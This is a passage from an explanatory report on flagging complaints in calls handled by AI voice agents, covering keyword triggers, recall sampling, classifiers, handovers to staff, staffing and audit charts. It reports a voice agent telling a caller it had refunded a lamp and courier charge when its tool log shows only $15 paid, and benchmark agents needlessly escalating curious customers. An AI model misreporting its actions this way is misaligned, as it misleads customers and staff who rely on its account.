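| "I'm ringing from my lawyer's office to move Tuesday's delivery." | The same words | Yes, on "lawyer" | No |
| "This is my fourth call about the same parcel. I do think somebody ought to look into it." | The same words | No | Yes |
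| "I'll be calling my lawyer." | "I'll be calling much later." | No | Yes |

The company could deal with the second caller by excluding "lawyer's office", but it would then need to exclude "my daughter is a lawyer" and other similar phrases one by one. The third caller meets the FCA's definition, because four calls about one parcel are a material inconvenience and she expects a response. No sensible phrase list would catch her, but a rule that counts repeat calls would, because the phone system's log shows four calls from the same number in a week.

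The keyword list can't help the fourth caller. Adding words that sound like "lawyer" would mostly produce false alarms. He may still reach a person if he repeats himself, as angry people tend to, because the system only has to transcribe the word correctly once.

### Precision and recall on one day

On a typical day, 200 of the invented company's 10,000 callers complain, and 156 of them (78%) use a listed phrase. Speech recognition transcribes the phrase correctly in 90% of those calls, so the trigger flags about 140 of the 200 complaints. It also flags 210 calls in which nobody complained.

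| Invented example, per day | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,590 | 9,650 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged calls that really are complaints, here 140 of 350, or 40%. Recall is the share of complaints that the trigger flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. In 44 of the 60 missed complaints, the caller used no listed phrase. In the other 16, the caller used one, but speech recognition failed to transcribe it correctly.

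The two causes need different remedies. A perfect recogniser would raise recall only to 78%, while a perfect list with the same recogniser would raise it to 90%. The averages also don't show that recognition is worse for some accents than for others. If the recogniser got the phrase right only 75% of the time for one group, the trigger would catch 59% of that group's complaints.

The trigger wrongly flags only about 2% of the calls without a complaint, but its precision is 40% because, as with the automatic judge, those calls are so common that they produce most of the flags. Precision therefore also depends on how common complaints are. If the number of complaints doubled to 400 and the trigger worked as before, precision would rise to 58%.

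Accuracy, the share of all calls that the trigger gets right, is as unhelpful here as it was for the judge. The invented trigger scores 97.3%, but one that never flagged anything would score 98%. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) reports a real example from software that tags machine-transcribed contact-centre calls. With one of the two speech recognisers, accuracy for the "call permission" tag was 91.8%, but the software found only 53.9% of the passages that should have had the tag. Across the tags in general, recall was clearly lower than precision.

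The company can learn more by breaking the day's flags down by phrase, assigning each call to the first one that matched:

| Phrase group (invented example) | Flagged calls | Complaints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complaint", "complain" | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| "speak to a person", "human" | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| "refund" near "still", "never" or "waiting" | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| "lawyer", "sue" | 40 | 5 | 13% |
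| All | 350 | 140 | 40% |

Deleting "lawyer" from the keywords would be a mistake, even though precision would rise to 44% and recall would fall only to 67.5%, because the five lost complaints come from people who are threatening to sue. Every complaint counts equally in precision and recall, however serious it is, so the company has to decide for itself how much each phrase matters.

The company should also test new phrases before adding them, by running each one on last month's transcripts and having someone check a few dozen of the calls it would have flagged. Suppose "not good enough" would add 110 calls a day, ten of them complaints. Employees would handle 11 extra calls for each extra complaint, compared with 2.5 calls per complaint for the existing list. This difference is easy to miss in the overall figures, because a recall of 75% and a precision of 33% with the new phrase included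 would look tolerable.

Only a quarter of the callers in the "speak to a person" row are complaining, but the other 105 asked for a person and got one, so few of those transfers are wasted. The company should report them separately, or its trigger will look much worse than it is. Some callers also have a legal right to speak to a person, even if the phrase has low precision for detecting complaints.

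Callers ask for a person in several ways. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they actively try to get round a bot, and 43.9% of those yell "human" or "person" at it. These figures suggest that closer to a quarter of Americans yell this, not "most Americans" as stated in the article's summary. Another 17% swear.

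One-word demands such as "person" belong on the list, but the trigger should count "person" only when the caller says little else. Otherwise it would match "I'm the person who rang this morning". Swearing is a weaker signal, since callers may be swearing at something else, such as a broken lamp. A listed word may also lose precision over time. Once callers discover that "lawyer" gets them past the voice agent, people with no complaint will start saying it.

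### Finding the complaints that the trigger missed

Employees handle every flagged call, so the company learns the number of true hits and false alarms through routine work. It has to look separately for the 60 missed complaints, among the 9,650 calls that the trigger did not flag.

The invented company draws 200 unflagged calls at random each day for five days and has reviewers decide whether each caller complained. In the 1,000 calls, they find six complaints. That is a rate of 0.6%, or about 58 missed complaints a day, and the estimate of recall is

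$$\frac{140}{140 + 9{,}650\times\frac{6}{1{,}000}} \approx 71\%.$$

This is close to the true value, but largely by luck, because the estimate rests on only six cases. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.22% to 1.30%, so the trigger could be missing anywhere from 21 to 126 complaints a day. Its recall, the share of complaints it catches, could be anywhere from 87% down to 53%.

More reviews narrow the range slowly. If the company found 30 complaints in 5,000 reviews over 25 days, it would estimate recall at between 63% and 78%. Sorting the calls first helps a little. If a classifier could pick out 500 unflagged calls a day that contained half of the missed complaints, and the company used about a fifth of its reviews on them, the standard error over five days would fall from 24 missed complaints a day to 20. The company can learn almost nothing from a single day's sample, because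 200 unflagged calls will contain no complaints on about 29% of days.

Reviewing unflagged calls need not add much work, because reviewers already hear 200 calls a day for the audit, nearly all of them unflagged. The company can add a sixth question to the review form, asking whether the caller complained, and weight the answers by stratum as usual. Reviewers have to answer it from the recording, because the transcript may omit the complaint.

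False positives are a bigger problem here than in the audit of agent errors. If reviewers wrongly see a complaint in 0.5% of ordinary calls, the 1,000 reviews will produce about five false complaints in addition to the six real ones, and the estimate of missed complaints will nearly double. A second reviewer should check each complaint found in an unflagged call, which takes less than two hours in total over the five days. This second check doesn't recover complaints that the first reviewer overlooked, so the corrected estimate will still be somewhat too low.

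Lawyers solved much the same problem when they began to search large collections of emails for evidence. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the documents that a search did not return, called the "null set", to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* discusses *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a 2018 case in which an American judge required the test. Lawyers had mostly used it to check machine-learning searches, but the parties in this case had agreed to use keywords. The judge considered the burden of the extra sampling proportionate.

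In a later dispute over a cooling fan worn round the neck, one party's sample of 2,397 documents contained two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but at the same rate, a null set of half a million documents would contain about 400 relevant documents that the search had missed. Whether that is a lot depends on how many the search found.

The invented company's elusion rate of 0.6% can mislead in the same way. It means that more than 99% of unflagged calls contain no complaint, but complaints are so rare that the figure would be 98% even with the trigger switched off.

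Sample sizes from legal practice don't work well here either. Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search*, a commentary on the Rockford case, mentions that about 385 documents are enough for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide for a rate of 0.6%, because it would allow a rate of 5.6%, or 540 missed complaints a day.

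*The elusion illusion and the AI revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have accepted or rejected. The equivalent for calls is to check how employees label the flagged ones. If they marked all 350 as complaints to save time, the company would calculate a recall of 86% instead of 71%. If they closed real complaints as "not a complaint", those calls would disappear from the figures. According to the law firm Sidley, the null set in the fan case included documents that matched a keyword but that a reviewer then rejected.

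### Classifiers and language models

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a keyword list, so in principle it can recognise the complaint from the woman with the missing parcel. Few published studies test this on real phone calls. *Prediction of User Request and Complaint in Spoken Customer-Agent Conversations* (Lackovic, Montacié and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on half of a set of 2,416 calls to the French health insurer Malakoff Humanis and tested them on the other half. The insurer's staff had tagged each call after it ended, marking 916 as complaints.

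The score was the average of the share of complaints that the classifier caught and the share of other calls that it cleared. Guessing would score 50%. The best classifier scored 70.3% on complaints, compared with 91.2% on telling two types of request apart. The words were more useful than the sound. Classifiers that used only audio scored 59.9% at most, and one that used six measurements of pauses scored 57%. The end of the conversation was slightly more informative than the beginning, which is a problem for a trigger meant to act early.

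At the invented company, a classifier that caught 70.3% of complaints and cleared 70.3% of other calls would flag about 3,050 calls a day to find 141 complaints, a precision of less than 5%. The invented keyword list scores 84% on the French measure. The gap suggests that the invented example is optimistic, and that a company shouldn't assume its own list has a recall of 70% before checking. It doesn't show that keywords beat classifiers, because the researchers used CamemBERT, a French version of the early language model BERT, without adapting it to the task, and gave it at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) from either end of conversations that could exceed 5,000 words. The staff's tags were probably inconsistent too.

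*Developing a Production System for Purpose of Call Detection* (Khasanova, Hiranandani and colleagues at Dialpad, 2022) compares rules with a classifier more directly, though for the different purpose of finding the sentence in which a caller explains why they are calling. The team first studied 2,000 transcripts and wrote 14 rules containing 111 text patterns. About half of the patterns matched likely sentences, and the rest excluded misleading ones. The team then used the rules, instead of hand labelling, to label the training data for a small language model. The finished system combined that model with some further rules.

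| Average over three kinds of business call | Precision | Calls in which it found a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| Rules and classifier | 89.6% | 88.3% |

The classifier found a purpose in many more calls than the rules did and lost only one point of precision. Before building it, the researchers had checked 1,000 calls by hand to see why the rules failed. Speech recognition errors contributed to 40% of the misses and gaps in the rules to 44.7%, with some overlap. The invented example's figure of 27% for misses caused by speech recognition looks low beside that 40%. The precision figures don't apply to complaints, because nearly every call has a purpose but only one in fifty of the invented calls contains a complaint.

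A third approach is to write the rule in plain English and apply it with a language model. AWS offers this alongside keywords. The user enters a statement, and a generative model is used to check whether it is true of the call. The statement *Customer is unhappy and expects us to do something about it* would come close to the FCA's definition of a complaint.

How well a model checks an escalation rule depends on the model and on how the company uses it. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, collected 371 written customer-support dialogues and tested models on a held-out part of them, using a rule that is hard to check with keywords. The agent should escalate if the customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times, in any words, not counting messages that add new information. The model had to decide whether the agent had followed the rule. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, was right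 56% of the time when given the rule directly, and 82% when the researchers' software, also called SCOPE, split the rule into narrow questions for the model and handled the rest of the logic with ordinary code. Another inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 91% with a program of this kind.

The large models read the whole rule at once. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, so a more expensive model isn't automatically a safe choice. Accuracy doesn't separate missed escalations from unnecessary ones. Mazza and Levi also work for Plurai, which developed SCOPE. Still, the task resembles the case of the missing parcel, and a phrase list couldn't have been used for it.

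Large models are also less consistent. Another of the paper's tests asked which items on a screen a user was referring to. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five identical runs for 37% of the cases, compared with 5% to 7% for two models running SCOPE's program. If a company uses a language model as its trigger, a flagged call may no longer be flagged when someone investigates it.

### Leaving the decision to the voice agent

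The voice agent is a language model that is already following the conversation, so the company could tell it to transfer callers who complain. This costs nothing extra and needs no second system, but the transfer then depends on how the agent responds to the caller's manner.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured that dependence in written chats. A language model played customers with different personalities, and the tested models had to handle each case according to a written policy. The facts and correct outcome of a case stayed the same for every customer. The customer-service part has 132 cases, and the researchers analysed 14 models in detail.

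One type of customer wanted to know the reason for everything. The comparison covered 41 cases in which the policy told the agent to approve the request and close the case. The agents handed 3.8% of these conversations to a manager when the customer was neutral, and 31.2% (179 of 574) when the customer wanted reasons. Of those 179 handovers, 152 counted as wrong endings.

Most of the agents had already done what the customer came for. The customer then asked why the problem had happened, and the only explanation in the available record was that it was an error. The agents replied that they couldn't see the cause and offered a manager. The researchers followed one such case across all 20 models in the benchmark. Seventeen handed the customer over, and three answered from the record and closed the case. By PHSO's test, someone who only needs an explanation isn't complaining, so a company that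 relied on these agents would fill its complaints queue with satisfied customers who only wanted to know what had happened.

Other talkative customers had a weaker effect on the handover rate, which was 21.1% for those who worried about side effects, 14.1% for those who wanted to hear their options and 11.7% for those who asked several questions at once.

Customers who gave up easily caused the opposite problem. They were the least likely to get a handover, although they most needed the agent to insist on one. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager. These customers said "never mind" as soon as the agent refused their request, and the agents let them go. The share of conversations that failed only because of how they ended rose from 0.7% to 25%.

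Simulated customers in text chats are a rough guide to phone calls, and one model, GPT-6 Luna, both played the customers and judged some of the results. The handover figures are more trustworthy because they came from fixed rules applied to the agents' actions. The agents' decisions about the customers' requests consistently varied little from one personality to another, but whether they ended the conversation properly did vary. That ending includes the transfer, which the company would be leaving to the agents.

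### When a keyword list is enough

Mazza and Levi describe regular expressions, the text patterns behind most keyword lists, as nearly free to run and perfectly repeatable, but say they miss anything their patterns don't contain. Their low cost and repeatability make them attractive for a decision the company has to make on every call. An employee who asks why a call was flagged can see the phrase and the second at which the caller said it. When a courier goes on strike, a supervisor can add a phrase in a minute without retraining a model.

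Speed is a weaker reason to choose keywords over a classifier than it used to be. The Dialpad classifier took no more than 0.51 seconds in 95% of cases on a single processor core, which is fast enough for a live transfer. Keywords also need more upkeep than they seem to, because a company that serves callers in three languages needs three lists, each covering the polite phrases that angry callers use in that language.

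Because the keyword list is easy to edit, a manager with a target for reducing complaints can meet it by deleting phrases, and every chart based on flagged calls will then show an improvement. Only the sample of unflagged calls would expose this, which is a good reason to have someone outside the manager's team run the sampling.

Keywords work best when callers are explicit. Someone who says "complaint", "lawyer" or "let me speak to a person" should be transferred reliably and immediately, and a language model should not be able to override the transfer. To catch other complaints, the company can run a slower check on unflagged calls after they end. If that check found 30 of the invented company's 60 missed complaints and wrongly flagged 1% of the other unflagged calls, recall would rise from 70% to 85%. Employees would handle about 476 calls a day instead of 350, and precision would fall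 to 36%. With only 30 complaints still missed, reviewers would need to listen to about 1,900 of the remaining calls, instead of 1,000, to find six.

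## What happens after a person takes over

Of the 350 calls that the invented company's complaint trigger flags each day, the system transfers 180 live and queues the other 170 for an employee to check afterwards. A correct flag helps the caller only if the employee knows what has already happened and has the time and authority to deal with the complaint.

### What the employee receives

Suppose the customer with the faulty lamp calls again two days later, having received only $15 of the refunds the voice agent claimed to have made. She says she never got her money and asks to speak to a person.

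If the system transfers only the call, the caller has to tell the whole story again. In *Agentic Metacognition*, a proposal for software that monitors AI agents, Xu (2025) says an agent should hand over the conversation log, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. Xu also recommends a readable summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped.

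Employees can't read a transcript while the customer waits, so in practice they use the summary, which a language model will usually write. If the model works from the transcript alone, it will repeat the agent's false claim, and the employee will tell the customer that she already has her money. The summary should therefore show the agent's actions from the tool log next to what the agent said.

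| Handover note (invented example) | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Caller asked for a person at 0:40 | Complaint trigger |
| Request | $80 for a faulty lamp and $50 for the courier | Today's call |
| Agent's actions | One refund of $15 on Monday | Tool log |
| Agent's statements | On Monday, that it had refunded the lamp and the courier | Monday's recording |
| In doubt | Monday's transcript gives the courier's charge as $15 | Monday's transcript |
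| Still in progress | Nothing | Tool log |

The last row is there to prevent double payments. An agent may start a refund seconds before the transfer, and an employee who doesn't see the refund in the account yet may issue another.

The call should go to someone who can approve a $130 refund, or the customer will be transferred and have to wait again. The flagged phrase helps identify the right employee. Callers who mention a lawyer can go to someone trained in legal complaints, and callers with a missing refund can go to someone who can send money.

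Xu also recommends telling the user that a handover is happening and why. On the phone, the agent should also say how long the wait is likely to be and offer a callback if the wait is long. Giving a reason that concerns the task, such as "I can't find the refund for your lamp", is better than telling a customer that she sounds upset. The agent also shouldn't promise what the employee will do.

After the transfer, somebody has to be responsible for the case until it closes. Spain's customer service law, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), has rules for this that would be sensible anywhere. The company must give the customer a reference for the complaint during the conversation and, on request, a record of what she said and when. It has to answer every point she raised, and it can't close the case just because the deadline has passed. The deadline is normally 15 working days,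 or five days for a billing dispute. The company can't send her a satisfaction survey until it has resolved the complaint.

These rules are easiest to follow when each case has one named owner. For the lamp customer, the owner should close the case when the payment system shows $130 in total, which may be days after the call. The 170 queued calls need owners even more, because nobody is waiting on the line to remind the company about them.

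### An experiment on takeovers at Alibaba

The most detailed evidence on how well takeovers work comes from written chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main online marketplace. The AI agent used is therefore more than two years old.

Alibaba selected 647 customer service workers at random and used their employee IDs to assign 302 to a treatment group and 345 to a control group. For the first two weeks of August, people handled all the chats. For the next 17 days, an AI agent took the treatment group's "AI-eligible" chats, which concerned standard problems. A designated worker watched each of these chats, could take over at any time and remained responsible for completing it. Workers in the treatment group still handled their other chats themselves, while the control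 group handled all of its chats without the agent.

The study covers 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were AI-eligible. Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed between the two periods:

| Effect of the AI arrangement | Length of chat | Customer contacts the platform again within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible chats | −15% | No clear change | −0.41 |
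| Other chats | −2% | No clear change | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |

Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, these differences are good evidence of the arrangement's effects. But they combine the effects of the AI agent and the takeovers. Customers rated only 17% of chats. The finding on repeat contacts is also uncertain, because when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts about AI-eligible chats rose by a statistically significant 2.5 percentage points.

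Ratings for the other chats probably rose because the workers could concentrate on them. They switched away from each of these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things while it was open.

The random assignment can't show which takeovers worked, because the chats that a person took over weren't chosen at random. To study that, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 AI-handled chats with chats that control workers handled from start to finish. The two chats in each pair had similar customers, workers and problems, and the customer's first message was similar in tone and urgency. The researchers then grouped the pairs by what happened in the AI-handled chat.

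In a technical escalation, monitoring software detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities. In an emotional escalation, the software detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. In other chats, the worker took over before the software reacted, or nobody took over.

| What happened in the AI-handled chat | Chats | Length, as reported | Length, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
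|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over first | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The converted column is needed because the reported percentages are differences in logarithms, which are close to the actual percentage changes only when the changes are small.

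After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, although the chat took longer. Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure. When workers chose to take over, the results were better than after emotional escalations, but ratings were still about half a point lower than in the matched chats.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to late timing and reduced effort. These escalations tended to come late in the chat, after customers' messages had become more negative. Judging by the reported averages, the AI agent had gone through roughly seven exchanges before an emotional escalation, compared with three or four before the other takeovers.

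The workers who then took over sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other takeovers. A language model classed 44% of their messages as proactive, compared with about 57% after other takeovers, and rated their solutions slightly lower. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues connect these differences to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts make no difference.

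The effort gap is real but small, at about one message per chat. Pay may also have contributed to it. Workers received a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but according to Wang and colleagues, their pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on how many they handled. A worker who spent a long time calming an angry customer in one of these chats would have earned no more for it than one who finished quickly. A company that wants its employees to make an effort with angry callers shouldn't pay them by the case.

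A bigger problem is that the pairs match only in how the chats began. Every customer in the emotional group became frustrated, while many customers in the matched chats presumably stayed calm. A frustrated customer would probably have given a human worker a low rating too, so some of the 0.928-point gap reflects the frustration rather than how the takeover went. Workers also chose which chats to take over early, and may have chosen the ones they could fix.

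Ratings were almost as low when the AI agent finished the chat alone, which suggests that many customers disliked dealing with the agent and that a person who arrived late didn't undo that. The low ratings after a takeover therefore aren't a sign that the takeover itself made customers less satisfied.

Early takeover is a plausible remedy, but testing it properly would require randomizing when a person takes over. The invented company could easily run such a test for a month. It would offer a person after the agent's first failed attempt in a random half of calls and after the third in the other half, then compare repeat calls and complaints.

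### Do angry words come too late?

If Wang and colleagues are right about timing, complaint keywords route calls to people late, and precision and recall don't measure that delay. By the time a caller says "lawyer", the agent may have failed him several times. Alibaba's software checked every message for signs of frustration and still tended to react late. A keyword list would probably react even later because it depends on an explicit word, and it would also miss a change in the caller's voice.

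But many complaints are different from Taobao's emotional escalations, where most customers started out calm. The customers' first messages averaged 1.73 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), and fewer than 5% had a problem that Alibaba classed as a complaint. Their frustration seems to have developed during the chat. A caller who opens with "I want to make a complaint about your courier" is already annoyed, so the trigger routes her to a person about as early as possible. The same applies to people who shout "human" as soon as they hear a bot.

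The timing problem therefore mainly affects callers whom the agent itself has annoyed. For them, watching the agent makes more sense than waiting for the caller to get angry. Alibaba's technical escalations worked this way. They made up two thirds of all takeovers and had the best results, but these cases were probably also easier, since the customer had usually not lost patience yet.

The company can use the agent's logs to trigger handovers that a keyword list can't. Xu suggests a handover when an agent makes the same tool call with the same inputs too often (for example, more than three times), when a step takes unusually long, or when the task needs human judgement. A voice agent could also hand over the call when the caller has corrected the same detail twice.

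The evidence for Xu's rules is thin. In a test on automated tasks, the agent succeeded in 75.8% of runs without monitoring and 83.6% with it. Xu credits the monitoring, but the monitored agent handed over only three of its 517 runs, and only one of those succeeded, so the handovers can't explain the 44 extra successes. The rules are still worth trying on calls, because the company already has the logs and callers often get angry only after a repeated failure.

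The Alibaba results also cast doubt on how the invented company handles the word "complaint". Most of the 90 callers a day it flags for that word do have a complaint, but they have to finish the call with the voice agent and wait for a callback. A live transfer would connect them to a person sooner, but the company can offer one only if enough employees are free.

### How many people it takes

Suppose first that the company transfers all 350 flagged calls live. The calls arrive over ten hours, and each takes an employee eight minutes, including notes. That makes 35 calls and 280 minutes of work per hour, which would fully occupy about 4.7 people. A manager might conclude that five employees are enough.

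They aren't, because calls don't arrive at regular intervals. Several callers may need a person in the same minute, and with five employees there is so little spare time that the queue takes very long to clear. The usual tool for estimating the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. Write *a* for the load, *s* for the number of employees and *h* for the average handling time. The chance that a caller has to wait is

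$$P_w = \frac{\dfrac{a^s}{s!}\cdot\dfrac{s}{s-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^s}{s!}\cdot\dfrac{s}{s-a}},$$

and the average wait over all callers is

$$W = P_w\,\frac{h}{s-a}.$$

The spare capacity is *s* − *a*. With five employees it is a third of one employee's capacity, and with six it is four times as large.

| Employees (invented example) | Share of time busy | Average wait | Callers who wait over 3 minutes |
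|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 20 minutes | 74% |
| 6 | 78% | 3 minutes | 29% |
| 7 | 67% | 1 minute | 10% |
| 8 | 58% | 18 seconds | 4% |

Idle time keeps the wait short, but a manager who looks only at how busy people are will be tempted to cut the seventh and eighth employees, who seem to do nothing for much of the day. Taobao's workers could absorb a sudden rush more easily because they handled about three chats at once, while an employee on the phone can talk to only one caller.

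The formula assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times vary widely and that nobody hangs up. Real callers do hang up, so the measured wait may be shorter than the formula predicts because the most impatient people have left. The average also changes. If a courier strike doubled the number of complaints, the trigger would flag about 486 calls a day instead of 350. With seven employees, that 39% increase would raise the average wait from about one minute to 12.

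The invented company can manage with fewer people because it transfers only 180 calls live, a load of 2.4. Five employees would answer 96% of callers within three minutes and, between them, have about 26 hours a day free from transfers. Checking the 170 queued calls would take about 23 hours if each also needs eight minutes. But an employee on a callback can't take a transfer, so in practice the company would need at least one more person. Transferring the 90 "complaint" calls live as well would raise the number needed for transfers from five to seven.

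The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its need for staff in 2025. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to The Market Online, the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. The Finance Sector Union claims in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

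The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts in August. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the employees. The union was a party to the dispute, so its account of the workload may be one-sided, and the increase in calls may have been unrelated to the bot.

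The forecast also looks too small to justify the cut. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take about 267 hours, which nine people could cover with six productive hours a day. To keep 45 people busy, each call would have had to take about 40 minutes.

### The right to reach a person

Spain has gone furthest towards a general right to reach a person. Its law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026) and *How does the Customer Services Act 10/2025 of 26 December affect insurers?* (García Caballero and Muelas García, 2026). But the law's preamble mentions a six-month period, so a company relying on the later date should check the transitional provision.

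The law covers basic services such as electricity, water, passenger transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sectors' rules first.

Under the text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, a company may not use automated systems as its only form of customer service. A customer talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point. A customer unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, who must join the call or, if that would take more than three minutes, phone back the same working day. The company can't use a long wait as a reason to end a call.

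The law also limits the wait, but the wording is unclear. It requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person, "on average", in less than three minutes. To transfer all 350 flagged calls live, the invented company would need eight employees if this means that 95% of callers must wait less than three minutes, or six if an average wait of less than three minutes is enough. The stricter reading is safer, because the company has to prove that it complied.

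The legal time limit starts when the caller asks for a person, even if speech recognition misses the request. A company that relies on keywords to detect these requests will break the rule when the keywords miss one, and its own figures won't show it. The company should also let callers press a key to ask for a person, and reviewers who listen to the daily sample should note any request the system missed.

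Other European rules are narrower. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand human intervention when a company's fully automated decision about them has legal or similarly significant effects. UK data protection law has a similar safeguard. These rules could cover an AI agent's refusal of an insurance claim but would not cover a mistake about opening hours. Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance has required firms that use online tools such as chatbots to provide a person on request before the customer signs. None of these rules gives callers a general right to have a person answer the phone.

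In the United States, two senators proposed such a right in 2025 as part of a bill against moving call centres abroad. According to Senator Gallego's office, the bill would require call centres to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a US call centre on request. Under the House version, customers could ask for the transfer with a simple voice command, according to an unofficial summary (congress.wiki, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). The last action listed for the Senate bill on the government site GovInfo is its introduction and referral to a committee on 29 July 2025 (*Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025).

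## How audit results are read from day to day

By the end of each day, employees at the hypothetical company have handled the 350 calls that the complaint trigger flagged, and reviewers have scored a random sample. The easiest mistake is to average the two sets of results together.

### Combining flagged and random calls

Suppose a reviewer checks all 350 flagged calls and finds an agent error in 105 of them. The other 9,650 calls contain 255 errors, so a random sample of 200 of them would include about five. Combining the two groups gives about 110 errors in 550 reviewed calls, or 20%, while the true rate across all 10,000 calls is 3.6%.

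Every one of those reviews may be correct. The average is wrong because flagged calls are 64% of the reviewed calls but only 3.5% of the day's calls. The company has to weight each group by its share of the day. With 5.3 errors in the random sample, which is the average number, the calculation is

$$\frac{350}{10{,}000}\times\frac{105}{350}+\frac{9{,}650}{10{,}000}\times\frac{5.3}{200}\approx 3.6\%.$$

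Leaving out the flagged calls would also understate the error rate. The rate among the remaining calls is only 2.6%, because the trigger has removed many of the bad ones.

The pooled rate can also change when the agent hasn't. If the company shortened its keyword list so that it flagged half as many calls, with the same share of errors among them, the pooled rate would fall from 20% to about 16%, while the weighted rate would stay at 3.6%.

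Pinterest has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A language model labels a daily sample that favours widely seen posts with high risk scores. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone did, so a plain average would overstate their share of views by about the same factor. Pinterest corrects for this by dividing each post's contribution by its chance of selection.

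The correction works even if the risk scores are poor. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes the same point about strata defined by a classifier.

### A chart of the daily error rate

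Even the weighted estimate will go up and down when the agent stays the same. A control chart helps the company tell which movements are too large to be chance. The company plots each day's estimate around a centre line, which it takes from several weeks of past results, and adds limits above and below. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a software manual, puts the default limits at three standard errors from the centre. For the invented company's Neyman sample, the centre is 3.6% and the standard error is 1.12 points, so the upper limit is

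$$3.6\% + 3\times1.12\% \approx 7.0\%.$$

If errors doubled in every stratum, the true rate would be 7.2%, only just above the limit. The standard error would also rise, to about 1.5 points, and that day's sample would have only about a 56% chance of producing a signal. One day without a signal is therefore weak evidence that errors have not doubled. Three such days in a row are much better evidence, because after a doubling they would happen only about 9% of the time.

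A chart with limits at three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 370 points, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from the software vendor SigmaXL. Half of those alarms would be at the upper limit, or one every two years on a daily chart. The invented company would get more, because the figure assumes normally distributed results. The usual condition for that assumption is at least five expected errors in the sample, according to the open textbook publisher eCampusOntario. The 75 information calls contain 0.75 errors on average, and each error found adds 0.8 percentage points to the day's estimate. Under the binomial distribution, the upper limit would give a false alarm roughly every seven months, which is still tolerable.

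The lower limit, about 0.2%, is useful for checking the reviewers. At the usual error rates, a Neyman sample with no errors should occur about once in a thousand years. If one does occur, the most likely explanation is that reviewers passed calls without listening or that somebody sent them the wrong list.

The limits also assume the mix of calls stays the same. Suppose refund calls double to 2,000 on a Monday and information calls fall to 5,000. The true error rate rises to 4.5%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of call. The company can plot a second line that always uses the normal day's weights, which would stay at 3.6%.

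Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, changes in the mix of content and inconsistent labelling cause more of the daily variation in estimates than sampling error does. Where this happens, limits based only on the standard error are too narrow, and labelling more items doesn't help much. The invented company should therefore compare its limits with how much the daily estimates varied in past weeks when nothing was wrong.

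### Detecting smaller increases

If errors rose by half in every stratum, the agent would mishandle another 180 calls a day, but the daily error rate would exceed the chart's upper limit on only about 12% of days. Averaging seven days lowers the standard error to 0.42 points and the upper limit to 4.9%. After a full week at the higher rate, the average would have about an 85% chance of exceeding that limit.

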